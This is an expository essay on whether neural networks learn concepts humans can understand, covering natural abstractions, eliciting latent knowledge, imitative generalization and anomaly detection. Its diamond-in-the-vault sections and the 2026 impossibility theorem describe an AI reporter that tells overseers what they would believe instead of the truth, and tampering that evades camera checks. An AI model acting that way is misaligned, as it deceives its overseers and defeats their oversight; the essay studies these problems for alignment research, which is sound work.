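Applying this to the trained agent shows how little follows from it. Suppose each of its 16 middle activations is either on or off. The layer then has 2^16 = 65,536 possible states, which can be divided into two groups in 2^65,536 ways. A description of 125 characters is 1,000 bits long, so descriptions of that length can pick out at most 2^1,000 of these divisions, a vanishingly small share.

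But the agent doesn't use most of the divisions either. How it uses this layer depends on the 51 weights that turn the layer into scores. At 32 bits each, the weights take up 1,632 bits, so every division the agent acts on has a description of roughly that length.

By the same reasoning, a language model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each has a complete description 200 gigabytes long. The distinctions it uses must be much easier to describe than an arbitrary list of states, but they could still be too complicated for anyone to understand. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show which distinctions a trained model uses.

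Their better argument is that researchers' methods favor concepts people can name. A probe needs labels, and people choose the labels, which helps explain why probes keep finding sentiment, places and truth. Even when a method starts without labels, researchers often judge it by whether they can name what it finds. The familiar concepts that fill the literature are therefore weak evidence about what else models have learned.

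Pierucci and colleagues don't have a confirmed example of a xeno-representation. One of their hypothetical examples is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids the expected final chord, and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. "Violated expectation" roughly covers all three, but the model might be tracking something more precise. To identify a xeno-representation, they would look for a structure that researchers can locate reliably and change with repeatable effects, while every description of it remains weak or unstable. This last criterion can't distinguish a structure that has no description from one whose description nobody has found, and the shape that chick sexers look for would have met it for decades.

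### Whether networks converge on our concepts

John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* gives a reason to reject step 2. A gas has far too many molecules to track, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects on anything some distance away. Any system that has to predict gases with little computation, whether a person or a network, should therefore end up using temperature and pressure.

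*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* uses this hypothesis to argue that networks will learn concepts that people already have or would have reached themselves. It adds that many parts of an advanced system need to use the same world model, so its concepts should have a consistent format. But it predicts that the internals of the system's heuristics will be ad hoc, though it suggests people could still work them out one at a time.

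The same essay concedes that language models don't yet fit this picture well. Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but it didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome.

Comparisons between networks also give mixed results. Pierucci and colleagues describe the *Platonic representation hypothesis* of Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which holds that increasingly capable networks approach one shared representation of reality, even if they learned from different kinds of data. After correcting for network size, Fabian Gröger and colleagues found much weaker evidence of overall agreement, though the networks still agreed about which items are close neighbours. For instance, two networks might both place "wolf" next to "dog" and "fox" but arrange animals as a whole quite differently.

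Even complete agreement among networks wouldn't show that people share the networks' concepts. Language models learn from human writing, which strongly favors human categories. Agents that learn by cooperating with each other are under less pressure to adopt those categories. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which such agents developed signals that worked almost perfectly for their task but were hard for people to interpret.

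### Learning a concept we lack

Another reply to step 2 is that people can learn new concepts, so a structure that matches no human concept now may match one later. Grandmasters learned new concepts from AlphaZero, and researchers have started to coin words for what language models learn.

This reply doesn't deal with the length of the description. One word can replace a long description only for someone who has already learned the concept, from examples or from simpler concepts. If a structure depended on ten thousand quantities with no pattern among them, a person couldn't learn it in a lifetime.

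A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives a reason to doubt that much of what networks learn has no human description. A network doesn't have enough weights to store "apples fall", "pears fall" and every similar fact separately, so training has to compress them into something like a theory. If training can find the theory, a well-designed search for explanations might find it too. But a theory that fits in a network with billions of weights can still be far too long for a person to understand.

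### Using a representation without translating it

Step 3 depends on what counts as reading. Pierucci and colleagues separate *identifying* a representation from *interpreting* it. Researchers have identified a representation if they can find it reliably and change it with repeatable effects. They have interpreted it if they can also say what distinction it encodes.

Suppose a structure X becomes active during certain mathematical proofs, pieces of music and social situations. Researchers know which other representations are close to it. They also know that strengthening it changes how the model plans, and that suppressing it removes this effect. They could predict and prevent some of the model's behaviour without being able to say what X represents.

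Knowing what something is similar to can be useful even if we can't define it. Cheng points out that no geometric term exactly fits the shape of a watermelon, but anyone can see that it is more like a cantaloupe than a banana. Smells are a more serious case, because many languages have few words for them. The Principal Odor Map, a network that Pierucci and colleagues discuss, places molecules closer together the more similar they smell to people. The map also predicts how the receptors and nerves of distantly related animals respond.

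Prediction and intervention can therefore show that a structure is present and that the network uses it, but they don't give people a model they can combine with the rest of what they know. If X means that someone has stolen a diamond, its owner should call the police, but they have no reason to if they know only that X is close to A and B and changes the model's plans. Step 3 is right for anyone who needs a question about the world answered in their own terms, but not for an engineer who only needs to detect or suppress a structure.

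### The diamond in the vault

Getting such an answer can be hard even when the fact is simple. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One of its networks, the predictor, takes camera video and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video looks just as good if someone swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the predictor has to represent the swap or the tampering in some form.

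Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can supply training answers only for scenes they understand, and two very different reporters would do well on those scenes.

The *direct translator* converts the predictor's model into human concepts. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief steals the diamond with a trick that no person would notice, the translator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is in the vault, and the simulator answers "yes".

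If people label all the training scenes correctly, training does not favour the translator. If they mislabel one of 1,000 scenes, a perfect simulator still matches every label but a perfect translator misses one, so training favours the simulator.

The missing fact in this example, that the diamond is gone, is easy to put into words. Eliciting it would therefore be a problem even if step 2 were false and everything a network learned had a short human description. Researchers would still need a way to train a reporter to give the true description instead of one that people find believable.

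If step 2 is true, the problem gets worse, because engineers might not get the translator by rewarding simple reporters. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but its length doesn't depend on the predictor's concepts. The translator can be short if the predictor represents solid objects, but may have to be much longer if the predictor represents only atoms or fields. If the gap between the predictor's concepts and ours is large enough, the simulator is simpler than the translator.

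Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy differences between the network's concepts and ours, where the network's are neither more detailed nor more general. They think language models might already do some of their thinking in ways that "may not have short explanations".

### Imitative generalization

Instead of translating a network's model, engineers could search for a model that people can use themselves. *Imitative generalization* looks for the notes z that would most help people make correct predictions. In simplified form, it scores the notes like this:

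score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the notes z, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability people would assign to yᵢ, the correct answer for the example xᵢ, if they accepted the notes. Since asking people about every possible set of notes would take too long, trained networks imitate their judgements.

Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs stands on snow. An ordinary network could learn to call a dog a husky whenever the bottom of the picture is white. The notes "huskies are fluffy and look like wolves" and "huskies have white pixels below them" fit the photographs equally well. But if people find the first note 10,000 times more plausible, it gets the higher score, and people who use it will recognise a husky on grass.

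The method only works if the notes can hold what a network would have learned. The essay *notes on learning the prior*, whose title uses an earlier name for the method, treats how to represent this background knowledge as the central issue. The notes needn't be plain text and could include a network with labeled parts, although someone would then have to make sure the labels were right.

Christiano and colleagues raise a deeper problem, which they call an *ontology mismatch*. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a model divides the world into. The notes that lead to the best predictions might not mention diamonds or robbers, so people could use them to predict the video but not to find out whether the diamond was safe.

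Christiano and colleagues don't think such a mismatch would be hopeless. Suppose aliens gave us the code for a simulation that we live in. Discovering its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but by watching the code run, we might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years. The right match might then seem obvious. But they want a procedure for recognising the right match with any model, and they didn't find one.

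### Eliciting latent knowledge in 2025 and 2026

Christiano and Xu worked on the problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which later held a contest for solutions. One idea in ARC's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator gives the same answer to both, so engineers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn this reward by getting both answers wrong.

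The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then tried an approach that avoids translation. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using scenes without tampering to find out why the predictor normally expects to see a diamond. In a new scene, engineers would check whether the same reason still explains the prediction. If it doesn't, something unusual is going on, and they can reject the plan without knowing what the predictor represents. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports detectors that worked very well on some tasks but not on others.

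Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes a later goal at ARC, which is to develop methods that reason about a network's structure to predict facts such as how often it will produce a certain output. These predictions should be at least as accurate as estimates made by running the network on many sample inputs. A method can meet this goal without using any concepts that people already have.

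*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that a model's concepts can be translated into human ones. It considers a linear translation, in which the strength of each human concept is a weighted sum of the strengths of the model's concepts. Human evaluators with this translation could understand the model's internal state and give more reliable feedback. The mathematics doesn't show that any real model has such a translation.

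Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on training with feedback. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, a training method that treats all equally capable agents alike may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will be dishonest in this way.

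This theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't establish how often training would go wrong. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and a method that favoured the direct translator could still work. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on what interpretability methods find inside a network. They assume that people and the agent divide the world into the same variables, so their result would hold even without an ontology mismatch.

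*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to improve the odds that a model is honest by training it under oversight of varying quality and telling it which quality applies. In deployment, the model is supposed to extrapolate to an ideal evaluator, better than any used in training. If the feedback depends only on the model's behaviour, Friedl and colleagues' theorem suggests that this method can make honesty more likely but can't guarantee it.

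### Reasons made to order

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit warns that a demand for reasons can produce misleading ones. His example is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go by combining search with a neural network. The search consists of lines of play that anyone can write down, but the network's evaluation of a position draws on a huge number of earlier games. Engineers could make AlphaGo "explain" this evaluation by showing a few lines of play chosen because they support it. A user might be convinced and still not understand why the program chose its move.

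Kulveit thinks people often do the same. They keep their conclusion even after someone refutes the argument they gave for it, because that argument wasn't what led them to it. A Go master who had to play only the moves he could justify would also play worse.

He suggests that experts describe their intuitions from the outside. For example, a teacher who doubts that a study method will suit a student might not be able to say why, but she could say that her doubts come from working with a hundred students and that similar doubts have usually proved right. Her listener can then decide how much to trust her judgement without knowing how she reached it. This works for judgements that someone has been able to check. But in the vault, a reporter could be right about every scene people understood and still fail on the first trick they didn't understand.

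### Where the sides disagree

| Position | View of the argument | What would count against the position |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng | Accepts all four steps | A readable set of rules that matches a language model where expert systems failed |
| Pierucci and colleagues | Treat step 2 as an open possibility, and reject step 3 if reading includes identifying | Searches that start without human labels and keep finding concepts people have or can learn |
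| Natural abstractions | Rejects step 2 for world models, but less confidently for heuristics | A distinction that many networks use to represent the world and that people can't learn |
| New human concepts | Rejects the idea that a missing concept must stay missing | Experts who keep failing to learn a concept despite good examples and plenty of time |
| Anomaly detection | Rejects step 3 for the purpose of spotting danger | Tampering that the detectors miss, or so many false alarms that people ignore them |

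Christiano and colleagues don't need to settle step 2, because the human simulator is a danger either way.

The experiment with AlphaZero and the grandmasters could be adapted to test step 2. Researchers could look for concepts that networks with different designs learn easily from examples but experts don't, even after months of practice with examples presented in several ways. If experts then learned one of these concepts from a better set of examples, that concept would no longer support step 2. A concept that experts failed to learn despite every such attempt to teach it would be better evidence for step 2 than any counting argument.
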